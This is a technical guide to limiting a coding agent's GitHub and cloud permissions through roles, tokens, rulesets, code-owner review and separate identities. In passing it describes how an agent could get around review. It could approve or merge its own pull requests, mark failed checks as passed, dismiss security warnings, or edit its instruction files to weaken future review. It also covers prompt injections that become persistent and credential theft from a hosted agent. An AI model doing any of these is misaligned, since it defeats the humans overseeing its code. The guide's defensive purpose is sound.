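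With these, an administrator who finds an unexpected pull request can tell that an agent opened it, look up what else happened in the same session and ask the right person about it. This is close to what Booth and colleagues wanted from logs. Some enterprises can also stream the text of Copilot requests and responses, though this feature is in public preview. That text could help show whether the person asked for the pull request or the agent decided to open it on its own.

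Only enterprise owners can use the agent log, which covers the last 180 days. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* also describes a list of agent sessions, but it covers only the past 24 hours. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* includes an `actor_is_agent` field even for an ordinary event such as a change of payment plan, but the equivalent list for organisations doesn't include the field for that event.

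GitHub can also label an agent much more easily when it runs the agent itself. It has no obvious way to detect that a language model is using a machine user's token, or that a company's own app is driven by an agent rather than a fixed script. A company that runs its own agents should give them account names that identify them as agents and keep a record of who started each task.

The name on commits also needs checking. A commit contains an author's name and email address, which normally come from the settings of the program that made it, not from the token used to push it. If the agent runs on the engineer's laptop with her settings, its commits may carry her name even though it pushed them as an app. rwaight's *Bots in GitHub Actions* includes instructions for setting the email address to the app bot's own.

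### Choosing for the engineer's agent

| Option | How it authenticates | How long the credential lasts | Where it works | Name on the action | If the owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Token in place of a password | No fixed limit, but GitHub removes it after a year without use | All the user's repositories | The user | Stops when she loses access |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Token in place of a password | Up to a year, or no expiry | Chosen repositories of one owner | The user | Stops when she loses access |
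| Machine user | SSH key or its own personal access token | As long as that key or token | Repositories where it has a role | The machine user | Keeps working |
| GitHub App as itself | Private key, exchanged for a token | 1 hour | Chosen repositories | The app's bot | Keeps working |
| GitHub App for a user | Token issued after the user's approval | 8 hours by default, with a six-month refresh token | Repositories open to both, or one of them | The user, with the app's badge | Stops when she loses access |
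| Deploy key | SSH key | No expiry | One repository | No user account; the key belongs to the repository | Keeps working |
| Workflow token | Token GitHub gives each job | Until the job ends, up to 24 hours | The workflow's repository | Usually github-actions[bot] | Keeps working |

The engineer wants her agent's work to appear under its own name, which rules out tokens on her account and an app acting for her. A workflow token can't reach all three repositories. Deploy keys could, but the agent couldn't open pull requests with them, and she would have three permanent keys to protect. This leaves a machine user or a GitHub App acting as itself.

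A machine user is simpler. One account can have a different role in each repository, and all the agent's work appears under one name. It is a reasonable choice for a small team that has nowhere to run a program that issues tokens. But someone has to look after the account's password, and a stolen token may keep working for months.

GitHub Apps are the better choice for this company because a stolen token expires within an hour, there is no password to steal, the agent's access doesn't depend on the engineer's job, and apps don't need paid seats. The company should register two. A "reader" app, installed on library and deploy, can read files but not change them. A "writer" app, installed only on notes, can change files there. A separate program keeps both private keys and gives the agent a token from whichever app it needs. The drawbacks are that the agent has two names in the log and the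 company has to maintain that program.

To let the agent propose changes, the company can give the reader permission to open pull requests, which GitHub separates from permission to change files. The company would also have to provide forks where the agent can push the proposed commits. Someone who stole the reader's private key could read library and deploy and open pull requests in both, but couldn't push to either.

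## What read, triage and write roles allow

Suppose the engineer wants her agent to read a private project under her personal GitHub account. She registers a machine user for the agent, opens the project's settings, clicks "Add people" and enters the machine user's name. GitHub offers no choice of role, so once the machine user accepts the invitation, it can push to the project as well as read it.

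In a private repository that belongs to a personal account, the owner can give collaborators only write access, according to GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository*. The same limit applies to invitations sent through the API. The default permission is "push", and the sender can choose another only if an organisation owns the repository, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for collaborators*. In the forum thread *Can I give read-only access to a private repo*, a developer asks for a workaround, and the reply only quotes the rule.

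Besides pushing code, the agent could, as a collaborator, merge pull requests, edit releases (the packaged versions that users download) and submit reviews that affect whether GitHub allows a merge. Only the engineer could add collaborators, make the repository public or delete it.

GitHub recommends moving the repository to an organisation, where the engineer can choose a role for the agent's account. An organisation can be free, but the free plan limits the features available in private repositories. If she pays for the full set on her personal account, she would also need a paid plan for the organisation to keep them.

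If she would rather leave the repository where it is, she can give the agent a read-only deploy key. The key is free, but it lets the agent fetch only the code, not the issues. An app or a token with read permission can also cover issues, but she would have to run a program for the app, and the token would put her own name on the agent's work. Whichever she picks, she shouldn't also invite the agent's machine user, because the invitation would give it write access.

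### The five roles in an organisation

Before 2019, organisations could choose only between read, write and admin. Giving someone any more than read access meant letting them change the code, according to GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019). GitHub therefore added triage, between read and write, and maintain, between write and admin. Each role includes everything the lower ones allow. These are the main additions in the current table, from GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*:

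| Role | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Read | Pull and fork the repository; open issues; comment; open pull requests from forks; submit reviews that don't count as required approvals; view workflow runs and published releases |
| Triage | Label, assign, close and reopen anyone's issues and pull requests; mark duplicates; request reviews; hide comments; delete discussions |
| Write | Push; merge pull requests; give approvals that count; publish releases and packages; edit and delete anyone's comments; create, edit, run and cancel workflows; change the secrets workflows use |
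| Maintain | Push to protected branches; edit the repository's description; configure how pull requests merge; limit who can interact with the repository |
| Admin | Manage access, branch rules, deploy keys and other settings; merge into protected branches without an approving review; delete issues; make the repository public; transfer or delete it |

The read role lets an agent download the whole repository. A developer in a forum thread wanted to show someone his code without letting them copy it, but no role allows that. An agent that reviews code needs only read access, which lets it comment on every pull request without its comments counting as approvals.

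The triage role doesn't allow changes to the code, but an agent with this role can still cause harm. If it wrongly decides that 200 issues in the library repository are duplicates, it can close all of them, and somebody then has to find and reopen the ones that weren't duplicates. It can also delete discussions, although deleting an issue takes admin access.

The maintain role allows pushing to protected branches, which the write role doesn't. (Rulesets, a newer way to protect branches, have their own lists of who can bypass them.) GitHub recommends maintain for project managers who don't need "sensitive or destructive actions", but that description understates the risk of giving the role to an agent. An agent that needs slightly more than write access shouldn't get maintain just because it is the next role up.

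### What write access includes besides pushing

The word "write" suggests editing files, and several of the role's other powers are easy to forget.

An agent with write access can merge other people's pull requests, and its approval counts where a repository requires one. It can also create status checks, the marks on a commit that report whether tests passed. If a team merges any pull request that has an approval and a passing check, the agent could supply both.

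An agent with the write role can create and edit releases and publish packages. In a shared library's repository, that could put the agent's code into other teams' products without anyone on those teams looking at a pull request.

The agent can also edit or delete anyone's comments on commits, issues and pull requests. If the engineer asks it to tidy up a long discussion, it might remove the one comment explaining why a change was unsafe.

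In deploy, running workflows is probably the most dangerous power. The agent could start or re-run a release without changing any files. It could also replace or delete a secret (a hidden value, such as a password, that GitHub supplies to workflows). A wrong value could make the next release fail, and nothing in the repository's files would show why.

Write access also lets an account dismiss some security warnings, including those from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for finding insecure dependencies. An agent told to get warnings down to zero could dismiss them all, which is much faster than fixing the code.

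### How grants add up

An account in an organisation can get a role in a repository through the organisation's "base permission", which applies to every member, through a team, or through a direct invitation to the repository. GitHub applies the highest role the account has from any source, including roles granted by an enterprise across its organisations.

A low grant therefore never cancels a higher one. If the base permission is write, inviting the agent to the deploy repository with read access can't restrict it. GitHub rejects an attempt to give a member a direct role below the base permission, so the engineer would see an error, but she wouldn't see one if an administrator raised the base permission later. According to GitHub's *Setting base permissions for an organization*, a change to the base permission affects existing members as well as new ones. If an administrator raised it to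 write, an agent that joined last year with read access could push to every repository the organisation owns.

Teams can have the same effect on a smaller scale. GitHub's *About organization teams* gives the example of an Engineering team that contains Application Engineering, which contains Identity. If an administrator gives Engineering write access to a repository, the two teams inside it get write access too. An agent in Identity can then push to that repository, even though nobody has changed its account and the administrator may not know the agent exists. GitHub advises giving the top teams only permissions that are safe for everyone below them. That advice was written with people in mind, and access that is safe for every employee may not be safe for an agent that follows instructions in a file.

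The company can avoid both problems by adding the agent's account as an outside collaborator, which gets no base permission and can't join a team. The account then has only the roles people have given it in particular repositories. It takes up a paid licence for private repositories unless the organisation is on a free plan, according to GitHub's *Adding outside collaborators to repositories in your organization*. Without fine-grained tokens, however, the company has less control over the account's credentials.

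According to GitHub's *Managing teams and people with access to your repository*, administrators can find conflicting roles on a repository's access page, where a "Mixed roles" warning appears beside each affected person and shows the source of the conflict. A program can also request an account's role from GitHub, but it should read the `role_name` field. The older `permission` field reports triage as read and maintain as write, so an agent that can close every issue in the library repository would appear to have only read access.

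### Proposing a change with read access

An agent with the read role can still contribute code by pushing its change to a fork and opening a pull request from there. If the repository is private, though, the agent may not be able to create the fork. GitHub's *Managing the forking policy for your organization* states that new organisations don't allow forks of private repositories by default. An organisation owner has to allow them, but a repository's administrator can then turn them off for that repository. Enterprise policies can also restrict where people create forks.

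The default makes it harder to keep an agent's access small. Without forks, an agent that can't create branches in the library repository can't submit a finished change. The write role would let it propose changes, but would also give it all the powers above, so the company could safely grant that role only with rules that limit what a writer can change. Otherwise, the agent can describe its fix in an issue and let the engineer make the change herself.

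Forks spread private code to more places, but that is a fairly weak reason to block them for an agent that can already download the repository. GitHub's *Forks* explains that when a person loses access to a private repository, GitHub deletes their forks of it, but copies on their own machines survive. A private fork also inherits the original's team permissions, though not those of individuals, so a team that can push to the deploy repository can push to the agent's fork of it. For this company, allowing forks of the library and deploy repositories seems better than giving the agent the write role in either.

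### Public repositories

On a public repository, an account with no role can normally read and fork the code, open issues, comment and propose changes through pull requests. Codex needed no role to open its issue at Wokwi. The engineer's organisation settings can't stop a machine user from doing these things elsewhere on GitHub, so she has to restrict its token or the commands it can run.

Repositories connected by forking share data, and GitHub warns that commits can remain accessible after someone deletes the fork that contained them. If the agent pushes a password to a public fork, the engineer should change the password, because deleting the fork may not hide it.

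Maintainers have recently gained more control over who can open pull requests and issues. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that in February GitHub let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests each user without write access can have open, and those opened by an AI agent count towards the user's cap. Another new setting lets only accounts with write access open issues. It would have stopped Codex at Wokwi, but it is off by default.

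GitHub's reason is that contributions have become much easier to produce but not to review. It says merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million. That increase shows how much reviewers are handling, but it is a poor measure of junk submissions because maintainers don't usually merge them. One critic called the February setting "anti-OSS" (open-source software) and wanted GitHub to detect pull requests from AI agents and let maintainers block only those. GitHub could do this reliably only for agents it hosts.

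People might also grant too much access because of the issue setting. If the library's maintainers turned it on, the agent would need the write role to report a bug. Having the agent send the report to the engineer would be safer than giving it that role.

### Working out what the agent can do

Roles apply to user accounts, including machine users, while a GitHub App has its own permissions. Suppose the company wants to use the two apps recommended earlier but hasn't built the program that issues their tokens, so for now the agent uses a machine user account that belongs to the organisation.

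The company has set the base permission to none, because a base permission of read would let every member read notes. All developers belong to a "developers" team, which has read access to library and deploy. A "release" team nested inside it has write access to deploy and contains the engineer and her colleague. The engineer has invited the agent's account to notes with the write role and to deploy with the read role. An administrator who heard that the agent explains failed releases has also added its account to the release team.

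The agent has two fine-grained tokens. One can read and change files in notes. The other covers library and deploy, where it can read files and can open and review pull requests.

To find the agent's effective permission, take its highest role in each repository, then keep only what the token also allows:

| | Role from teams | Direct role | Highest role | What the token allows | Effective permission |
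|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| notes | None | Write | Write | Read and change files | Read and push |
| library | Read | None | Read | Read files; open and review pull requests | Read, propose changes and comment |
| deploy | Write | Read | Write | Read files; open and review pull requests | Read, propose changes and give approvals that count |

The mistake is in the deploy repository. The engineer chose the read role, but the release team has the write role, and GitHub applies the higher of the two. She could easily miss this. If she tested the setup by having the agent push to deploy, GitHub would reject the push because of the token, and the setup would seem correct.

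But the token lets the agent review pull requests, and its account now has the role that makes its approvals count. If the deploy branch requires one approval, the engineer could open a pull request and her agent could approve it, leaving her colleague out of the decision. The wrong role also makes later credential mistakes more serious, because if someone replaced the token with one that could change files, the agent could immediately push to the deploy branch.

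The administrator should remove the agent from the release team. The agent will keep the read role in deploy from the engineer's invitation, but it will lose access to library, which it had only because the release team is inside the developers team. The administrator can restore that access by inviting the agent to library directly with the read role. This is better than adding it to developers, because the agent won't gain write access if someone later gives that team more permissions. As long as the base permission stays at none and nobody adds the account to another team, the agent can push to notes but can only read and propose changes in deploy and library.

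## Limiting what write access can change

Suppose the company bans forks of its private code. Anyone who wants to propose a change to library then has to create a branch there, which requires write access, so the company gives the write role to all its developers and to the agent's machine user. That role also lets them push straight to main, but the company wants one of library's maintainers to read every change before it reaches main.

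GitHub can limit what write access can change through branch protection rules or the newer rulesets. A ruleset consists of the branches it covers, the rules for them, and a "bypass list" of roles, teams or apps that can ignore those rules. Several rulesets can cover the same branch. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, anyone who can read a repository can also see its rulesets, so an agent can look up why GitHub refused its push. Rulesets require a paid plan in private repositories, so a company on the free plan should give its agent only read access to them.

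### One pull request, from push to merge

Suppose the agent has fixed a bug in how a library reads dates, and a ruleset requires a pull request for changes to main. GitHub rejects the fix if the agent pushes it directly to main. The agent can push it to a new branch unless a push ruleset blocks one of the files it changed. Push rulesets cover every branch of a private repository and its forks. If the agent were on the bypass lists for both rulesets, GitHub would accept either push, so those lists are the first place to look when an agent gets past a rule.

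The agent then opens a pull request. GitHub decides whom to ask for a review by reading a file called CODEOWNERS, which lists the people or teams responsible for each part of the repository. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that GitHub uses the copy on the branch that would receive the change. So the agent can't choose its own reviewer by editing CODEOWNERS in the same pull request.

A ruleset can require certain status checks, such as tests, to pass before anyone merges. But the agent's write access lets it set the results of those checks, so it could mark a failed test as passed. An administrator can prevent this by choosing which app has to report the result.

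Then people review the change. GitHub counts approvals only from accounts with write access, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. If a reviewer requests changes, nobody can merge until that reviewer approves or someone dismisses the review. Anyone with write access can normally dismiss it, including the agent that wrote the code. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting that limits dismissal to chosen people, teams or apps.

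Suppose a maintainer approves the fix and the agent then pushes another commit. If the ruleset dismisses stale approvals, the approval disappears and somebody has to approve the new version. A milder setting keeps old approvals, but the latest changes need approval from someone other than whoever pushed last. Keeping old approvals saves time when a pull request has many reviewers, but GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams that worry about unreviewed code getting into an approved pull request.

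Agents are another reason to prefer dismissal. If a developer pushes the late commit to her own approved pull request, the milder setting keeps the maintainer's old approval and lets any other account with write access, including the agent's, approve the new code.

Once the pull request meets every requirement, anyone with write access can merge it, so the agent can merge its own fix. Some teams have GitHub merge automatically at that point. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, notes in its setup guide that automatic merging still waits for the same requirements.

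### An agent that can approve

In the January 2026 blog post *GitHub has to change*, a bot needed the write role to create pull requests, and that role also let it approve them. The post warns that a coworker "could just nag at the bot until it approves a PR". Restricting the bot's token doesn't solve this, because the permission to open pull requests also covers reviewing them.

The post describes a workaround it calls "stupid". The company creates a team of all its human developers, makes that team the code owner of the whole repository, and requires a code owner's approval for every change. The bot can still submit an approval, but it isn't a code owner, so a human has to approve too.

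Requiring code owner review works, but it is easy to break. When several lines in CODEOWNERS match a file, GitHub uses the last one. If somebody adds a later line for the docs folder and leaves the owner blank, any account with write access, including the bot's, can approve changes there. GitHub also skips any line with a syntax error, and it assigns no owner if the listed team lacks write access. The CODEOWNERS file itself needs a human owner, or the bot could approve changes to it.

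GitHub already had a better option when the post appeared. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) released a preview of a rule that requires approvals from a specific team before anyone merges changes to chosen files. The rule became generally available in February 2026 (GitHub, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). It is part of the ruleset, which only administrators and people with a special permission can edit, so nobody can weaken it through a pull request. Charlie Labs recommends requiring one approval from a team made up only of humans. A repository under a personal account can't use this rule because it has no teams.

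The post's broader complaint, that GitHub trusts an account with the write role until someone restricts it, is still fair. The post favors a low-trust account type for agents that starts with almost no permissions. It also asks for a way to limit an agent to one branch. Rulesets can do that, but an administrator has to know that the agent exists and set up the rules before the agent does any damage.

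### One person with two accounts

A human-only team stops the agent from approving the engineer's work, but she can still approve the agent's. She can tell the agent what to write, have it open a pull request under its own name, and then approve it. GitHub records the agent as the author and the engineer as the approver.

Whether this matters depends on what the approval is for. If the company only wants a human to read the agent's code before it goes into the library, her approval is enough. But many companies require two people so that no single employee can put a harmful change into their software. The engineer used to need a colleague's approval to make such a change, but now that she has an agent, she can make it alone.

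Requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push doesn't help much. A developer's approval wouldn't count if she had pushed her own code to the agent's branch, but she could have the agent push the code instead.

The company could require two approvals from the human team, so that a second person would have to review the agent's work. However, GitHub's rules don't vary the number of approvals by author, so a change that a human wrote would need three people. The company could also remove the engineer from the approving team, but in deploy that would leave only her colleague, and nobody could approve the colleague's changes.

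A more precise solution is a custom status check. A small app could look up who owns the agent that opened a pull request and report failure until someone other than the owner approves. The ruleset would accept the result only from that app. This takes some programming and an up-to-date list of agents and their owners, and it works less well if several people instruct the same agent. It still seems worth building for a company with many agents. A company with a single agent could just require two approvals for the few files where a bad change would do the most harm.

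### What Copilot cloud agent is not allowed to do

GitHub has solved this problem for its own agent, because it knows who started each task. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns users that if they asked Copilot for a pull request, their own approval won't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it.

GitHub also restricts Copilot cloud agent in other ways:

- Only people with write access can give it work, and it never receives comments from anyone else.
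- It can push to only one branch. If someone mentions it on an existing pull request, that is the pull request's branch. Otherwise GitHub creates a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`.
- It can't run Git's push command or other Git commands directly. GitHub gives it only a simple way to push.
- It opens pull requests as drafts and can't mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them.
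- The repository's workflows don't run on its code until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".
- A firewall restricts its internet access.

GitHub also removes hidden text from issues and comments before the agent reads them, which makes some prompt injections harder. This doesn't stop malicious instructions written in visible text.

People can also set up "automations", which start Copilot on a schedule or when something happens in the repository. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to whoever created the automation, so that person can't approve them. By default, automations ignore events caused by people without write access. The creator also chooses which tools the automation can use.

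Companies are more likely to remove the hold on workflows than any other limit, because the agent's tests don't run until someone approves them. The hold exists because a workflow may have access to passwords or permission to release software, and the agent may have changed the workflow file itself. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced a setting that lets a repository's administrators remove the hold. GitHub acknowledged the security risk and left the hold on by default. Removing it is reasonable in library if the workflows there only run tests and have no secrets. In deploy, removing it could let code that nobody has read run with access to the company's cloud account.

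### AI reviewers and proof that a human is there

Copilot code review is a separate product that comments on other people's pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) introduced approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. The feature was in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits. Later that autumn, GitHub advertised approvals alongside a more thorough level of review called Max.

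In August, GitHub (2026) had also extended automatic reviews to pull requests that bots open, if the organisation allows reviews without a Copilot licence. The engineer's agent could now open a pull request in library, receive the one required approval from Copilot and merge the change without anyone at the company looking at it. Requiring an approval from a human-only team prevents this.

But even that team can't guarantee that a human approved a pull request, because an agent that finds the engineer's token on her laptop can approve its own pull request as her.

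GitHub asks people to prove their identity again before some sensitive actions, a feature it calls "sudo mode". In autumn 2026, it added an option called "proof of presence", which makes employees authenticate again through their company's login service, possibly with a second factor such as a code on their phone. During the public preview, the option works only with Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, according to GitHub's *Sudo mode*.

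GitHub's list of protected actions includes creating an access token and changing a ruleset. Approving or merging a pull request isn't on the list, although GitHub says the list is incomplete. Proof of presence can therefore make it harder for an agent in the engineer's browser to turn off the rules, but a company shouldn't assume that it will stop the agent from approving code as her. After a successful check, ordinary sudo mode lets the user take other sensitive actions without a new prompt until two hours pass without one.

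GitHub limits write access further on npm, its registry of JavaScript packages. An automated program can have a token that only lets it "stage" a new version of a package, which a maintainer must then publish using two-factor authentication. If the library is an npm package, an agent with this kind of token can prepare a release but can't publish it.

### Having another program do the writing

An agent can also contribute changes without receiving write access. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool for running agents inside GitHub's workflows, gives the agent read-only access by default. A separate job makes the changes that the agent requests, if they are on a list that the workflow's author has written. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how this works for code:

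1. The agent edits and commits files in its own temporary copy of the repository, then records a request for a pull request.
2. The software exports the commits as a patch, a file that describes the changed lines.
3. A separate job, which has write permission, checks the request against the workflow's limits. The defaults are one pull request per run, 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes.
4. The job applies the patch to a new branch, pushes it and opens a draft pull request. The agent can't change the draft setting.

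The agent never holds a credential that can write to the repository. If an instruction hidden in an issue leads the agent to try to delete every branch, the attempt will fail. The agent could still put harmful code into the patch, which a reviewer would have to notice, or copy private text into a comment it is allowed to post.

Companies also need to choose carefully which actions to permit. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* can be set to let agents approve a workflow run that is waiting for permission and, experimentally, merge pull requests. A company that turns on both options gives agents two decisions it probably wanted a human to make. The documentation recommends letting agents comment in reviews instead of approving or blocking changes. GitHub warns that "things can still go wrong" even with careful supervision, and companies use the tool at their own risk.

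This arrangement suits jobs that someone can describe in advance, such as updating a library's documentation every week. It is less convenient for an agent that works with the engineer all day, because the separate job acts only after the agent has finished. Pull requests created this way also don't start the repository's tests unless someone configures them to. The engineer could still copy the basic idea by having the program that issues her agent's tokens accept patches from the agent and push them itself. The agent would then never need a token with write access.

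### Files the agent shouldn't change unreviewed

Some files determine what other files, programs or people are allowed to do. An agent that can change these files without review can get around many of the limits above.

Workflow definitions control what runs and which secrets it receives, so the agent's token should lack permission to edit them. Reviewing edits before a merge may be too late, because some workflows run as soon as someone pushes a branch. An agent's edit to CODEOWNERS changes who must review later pull requests, though not the one that contains the edit.

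The agent's own instructions are easier to overlook. Many coding agents read a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` when they start. Suppose a prompt injection on a web page causes the engineer's agent to add a line to that file, with an instruction to post logs publicly whenever a test fails. In later sessions the agent reads that line as an instruction from her, so an injection that should have lasted one session becomes permanent. Settings files that list which commands the agent can run without asking carry the same risk, and an agent may change those without being under attack, just to avoid another interruption.

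Since June 2026, Copilot code review has also read `AGENTS.md` from the top folder of a repository (GitHub, 2026). An agent that adds "don't comment on changes to error handling" to that file could make the review less likely to flag problems in its future work.

Agentic Workflows by default refuses patches to all these files and to any top-level folder whose name starts with a dot, where many tools keep their settings. It also refuses patches to files that list a project's outside packages, because an agent could add a malicious package, and to README files, because agents often read them for background.

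The agent can push to notes without review, so the engineer shouldn't keep its instructions there unless a push ruleset blocks changes to those files. GitHub's rules protect only files on GitHub. If the agent runs on her laptop, it may be able to edit the local copy of its instructions and never push the change. She can prevent that by running the agent under a separate user account on the laptop, with permission to read those files but not write to them.

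### Rules for library

For library, the company needs two teams with no agents in them. "Developers" contains all the company's developers, and "maintainers" contains the people who look after library, including the engineer. Both teams have the write role. The agent also has the write role, but through a direct invitation. The sensitive files are workflow definitions, CODEOWNERS, agent instructions and settings, and the lists of outside packages.

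| Ruleset | What it covers | Rules | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent branches | Every branch except main and those starting with `agent/` | Nobody may create, update or delete these branches | Developers |
| Merging | main | Nobody may update the branch | Maintainers |
| Review | main | Require a pull request and one maintainer's approval; dismiss stale approvals; require approval of the last push by someone else; let only maintainers dismiss reviews; require tests to pass, as reported by the GitHub Actions app; block force pushes (which can erase history) and deletion | Nobody |
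| Sensitive review | main | Require two maintainers' approvals for changes to sensitive files | Nobody |
| Sensitive pushes | Every push | Block changes to sensitive files | Developers |
| Releases | All version tags | Nobody may create, update or delete tags | Maintainers |

With these rules, the agent can push only to branches whose names start with `agent/`. The "merging" ruleset should also stop it from merging into main, since a merge updates main, but the company should test this with the agent's account. To change a workflow file, the agent has to ask a developer to edit it and propose the change.

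The rulesets are separate because a bypass applies to all the rules in a ruleset. If the rules for merging and review were in the same ruleset, every maintainer allowed to merge could do so without a review. Honeydew, a software company, also advises its customers to use separate rulesets, so that an app that needs to skip a test doesn't also skip the required approval.

Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* recommends similar protections for branches that agents work on and advises treating the removal or renaming of a required check as high risk. An agent could weaken the tests more simply by deleting one that fails. The rules for library don't prevent that, so a maintainer should look closely at any change to the tests.

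The rules also don't restrict the write role's other powers, so the agent's token should only allow it to change ordinary files and work on pull requests. Even then, the agent could close a colleague's pull request. The engineer can still approve her agent's changes to ordinary code by herself. That seems acceptable in the library repository, because she is one of its maintainers and would be trusted to review the same code from anyone else. In the deploy repository, the agent should keep the read role.

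### The cost in review time

These limits depend on maintainers reading what the agent writes. If it opens eight pull requests a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the maintainers spend 80 minutes a day on one agent. Because GitHub dismisses stale approvals, any correction made after approval needs another review, which adds to that time. Urgent fixes also have to wait for review. Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* tells developers to plan for reviews to avoid last-minute delays, but they can't do this for emergencies.

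The stronger objection is that tired reviewers will approve anything. If so, the rules produce a record of human approval without much human attention. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens as agents submit more code. The high approval rate for permission prompts that Parkinson and colleagues cite suggests that it does, but clicking "allow" on one command is different from reviewing a pull request. GitHub accepts part of the objection, writing in a November 2026 post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* that human reviewers "can't read every line of that growing volume".

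GitHub's answer is more AI review. The same post reports that Copilot found 57% to 67% of the real problems in pull requests, depending on the level of review, and that 69% to 75% of the problems it flagged were real. These are GitHub's figures for its own product, and they are probably somewhat high, because GitHub estimated the number of real problems from what other agents and humans had found, which leaves out any that everyone missed. A reviewer that misses a third of known problems is useful as a first reader, but it shouldn't be the only reviewer for code that several teams depend on.

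The maintainers can save their attention for the changes that need it. The required reviewer rule lets them exclude folders, so they could stop requiring a maintainer's approval for the library's documentation and let Copilot approve those changes. They can also limit how much the agent submits. GitHub's cap on open pull requests applies only to users without write access, so the engineer would have to set that limit in the agent's software, for example by blocking a fourth pull request until someone has dealt with the first three.

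## Separate identities in the cloud

GitHub's rules control who can change the files in deploy, but the company's software runs in its cloud account. Anyone with a password to that account can change or delete the software without using GitHub, so the account needs its own identities and limits. The agent only needs to read logs there, and only deploy's release workflow should make changes.

### Roles, service accounts and managed identities

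Suppose the company uses AWS, Amazon's cloud. In AWS, a role is a principal that a person or program takes on temporarily, whereas a GitHub role is a set of permissions given to an account. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* explains that a role has a trust policy, which specifies who may take it on, and a permissions policy, which specifies what it may do. A new role has no permissions until someone adds them. A program that takes on a role gets temporary credentials, which normally last an hour. AWS also lets the company create users with permanent keys, but a stolen key works until somebody cancels it.

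Google Cloud gives programs service accounts. Each has a recognisable email address and a number that appears in its tokens, according to Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*. If a company attaches a service account to a virtual machine, any process on that machine can get a token for that account. An agent on a shared build server would therefore have the server's cloud access, even if the company had given the agent a separate account.

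In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a program can have a managed identity. Azure creates and replaces the credentials, so nobody has to store a password where an agent might find it. Several programs can share a managed identity, but then the log doesn't show which one acted.

This is easiest for programs that run inside the cloud, but the engineer's agent runs on her laptop, so something has to fetch its credentials. The program that issues its GitHub tokens could also take on an AWS role and pass the temporary credentials to the agent. AWS lets the program name each session it starts. If the program named each session after the agent's task, an administrator could look up which task a request belonged to.

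### Identities made for agents

The three providers now also offer identities designed for AI agents. Microsoft describes its version, Entra Agent ID, as generally available. Administrators create a "blueprint" for a kind of agent and use it to create individual identities. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) lists two newer parts, a setup wizard in preview and a guide to using an AI coding agent for setup. A coding agent that runs the setup commands itself needs permission to create identities and credentials, which is far more access than most agents should have. Microsoft is also previewing a policy that disables an agent's identity after 90 days without activity and eventually deletes it.

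Amazon's product is Bedrock AgentCore Identity. Its documentation carried a preview label in 2025, but the current pages don't. According to AWS's *interface IWorkloadIdentity*, each identity links an agent's AWS roles, its OAuth connections and its keys for other services. AWS creates the identity automatically when a company runs an agent on AgentCore. If the agent runs elsewhere, such as on the engineer's laptop, the company can create one by hand.

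Google's Agent Identity gives each agent a name based on SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs. Google also issues the agent a certificate valid for 24 hours. It ties the agent's tokens to this certificate, so a thief who copies a token can't use it on another machine. According to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*, policies that allow or deny an agent access are generally available. A principal access boundary, which puts a hard limit on the resources an agent can reach, is still in preview for agents.

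Google Cloud says agent identities are more secure than service accounts because each one belongs to a single agent and lasts only as long as that agent does. A company could get much the same benefit by creating a service account for each agent, but it would have to remember to delete the account afterwards. Agent identities also tie tokens to a certificate, which is harder to reproduce with service accounts.

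Google's older arrangement also had a weakness. VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* reports that Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, extracted the credentials of the service account that Google supplied with a hosted agent. With them, the researchers could read the customer's stored files across the project, because the account had that access by default. Google updated its documentation and directed customers to agent identities. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an agent identity gets default access to the model and to the agent's own logs, sessions and memories.

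An ordinary AWS role is enough for the engineer's agent, because the agent uses only one cloud and its GitHub access is handled separately. AgentCore Identity would be more useful if the agent also had to connect to a calendar, a chat service and a customer database on behalf of several people.

### An identity in the account or a whole account

The company could put the agent's role in the AWS account that runs the company's software, or give the agent a separate AWS account. An AWS account holds machines, databases and stored files, and has its own bill. Google's nearest equivalent is a project, and Azure's is a subscription.

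| | Agent's own role in the company's account | Agent's own cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent is next to the company's data, and policies have to keep it out | The account starts empty, and access to data elsewhere needs permission from both accounts |
| Quota | The agent and the company's software share the same limits | The agent has its own limits |
| Billing | The agent's costs are mixed with everything else unless someone labels them | The agent's costs appear separately, though the company still pays |
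| Administration | An agent that can change settings may affect live software | The agent can have broad powers over its own account |

Clouds set quotas on how many machines a customer can run and how many requests it can make, and these are easy to overlook. Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommends several roles for an agent, including one that lets it use the project's quota, which it shares with everything else in the project. If an agent got stuck in a loop and started hundreds of test machines, the company's software might be unable to add machines on a busy day. An agent whose AWS role only lets it read logs can't start machines, but it can still use up some of the account's request quota.

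A separate account is better for experiments. The engineer could let her agent build databases, break them and start again, and an administrator could delete the account afterwards. But the agent couldn't explain failed releases from there unless it also had access to the production account, where the live software runs. For now it only reads logs, so a read-only role in production is enough. If she later asks it to build infrastructure, the company should add a separate account for that work and leave the production role as it is.

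### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

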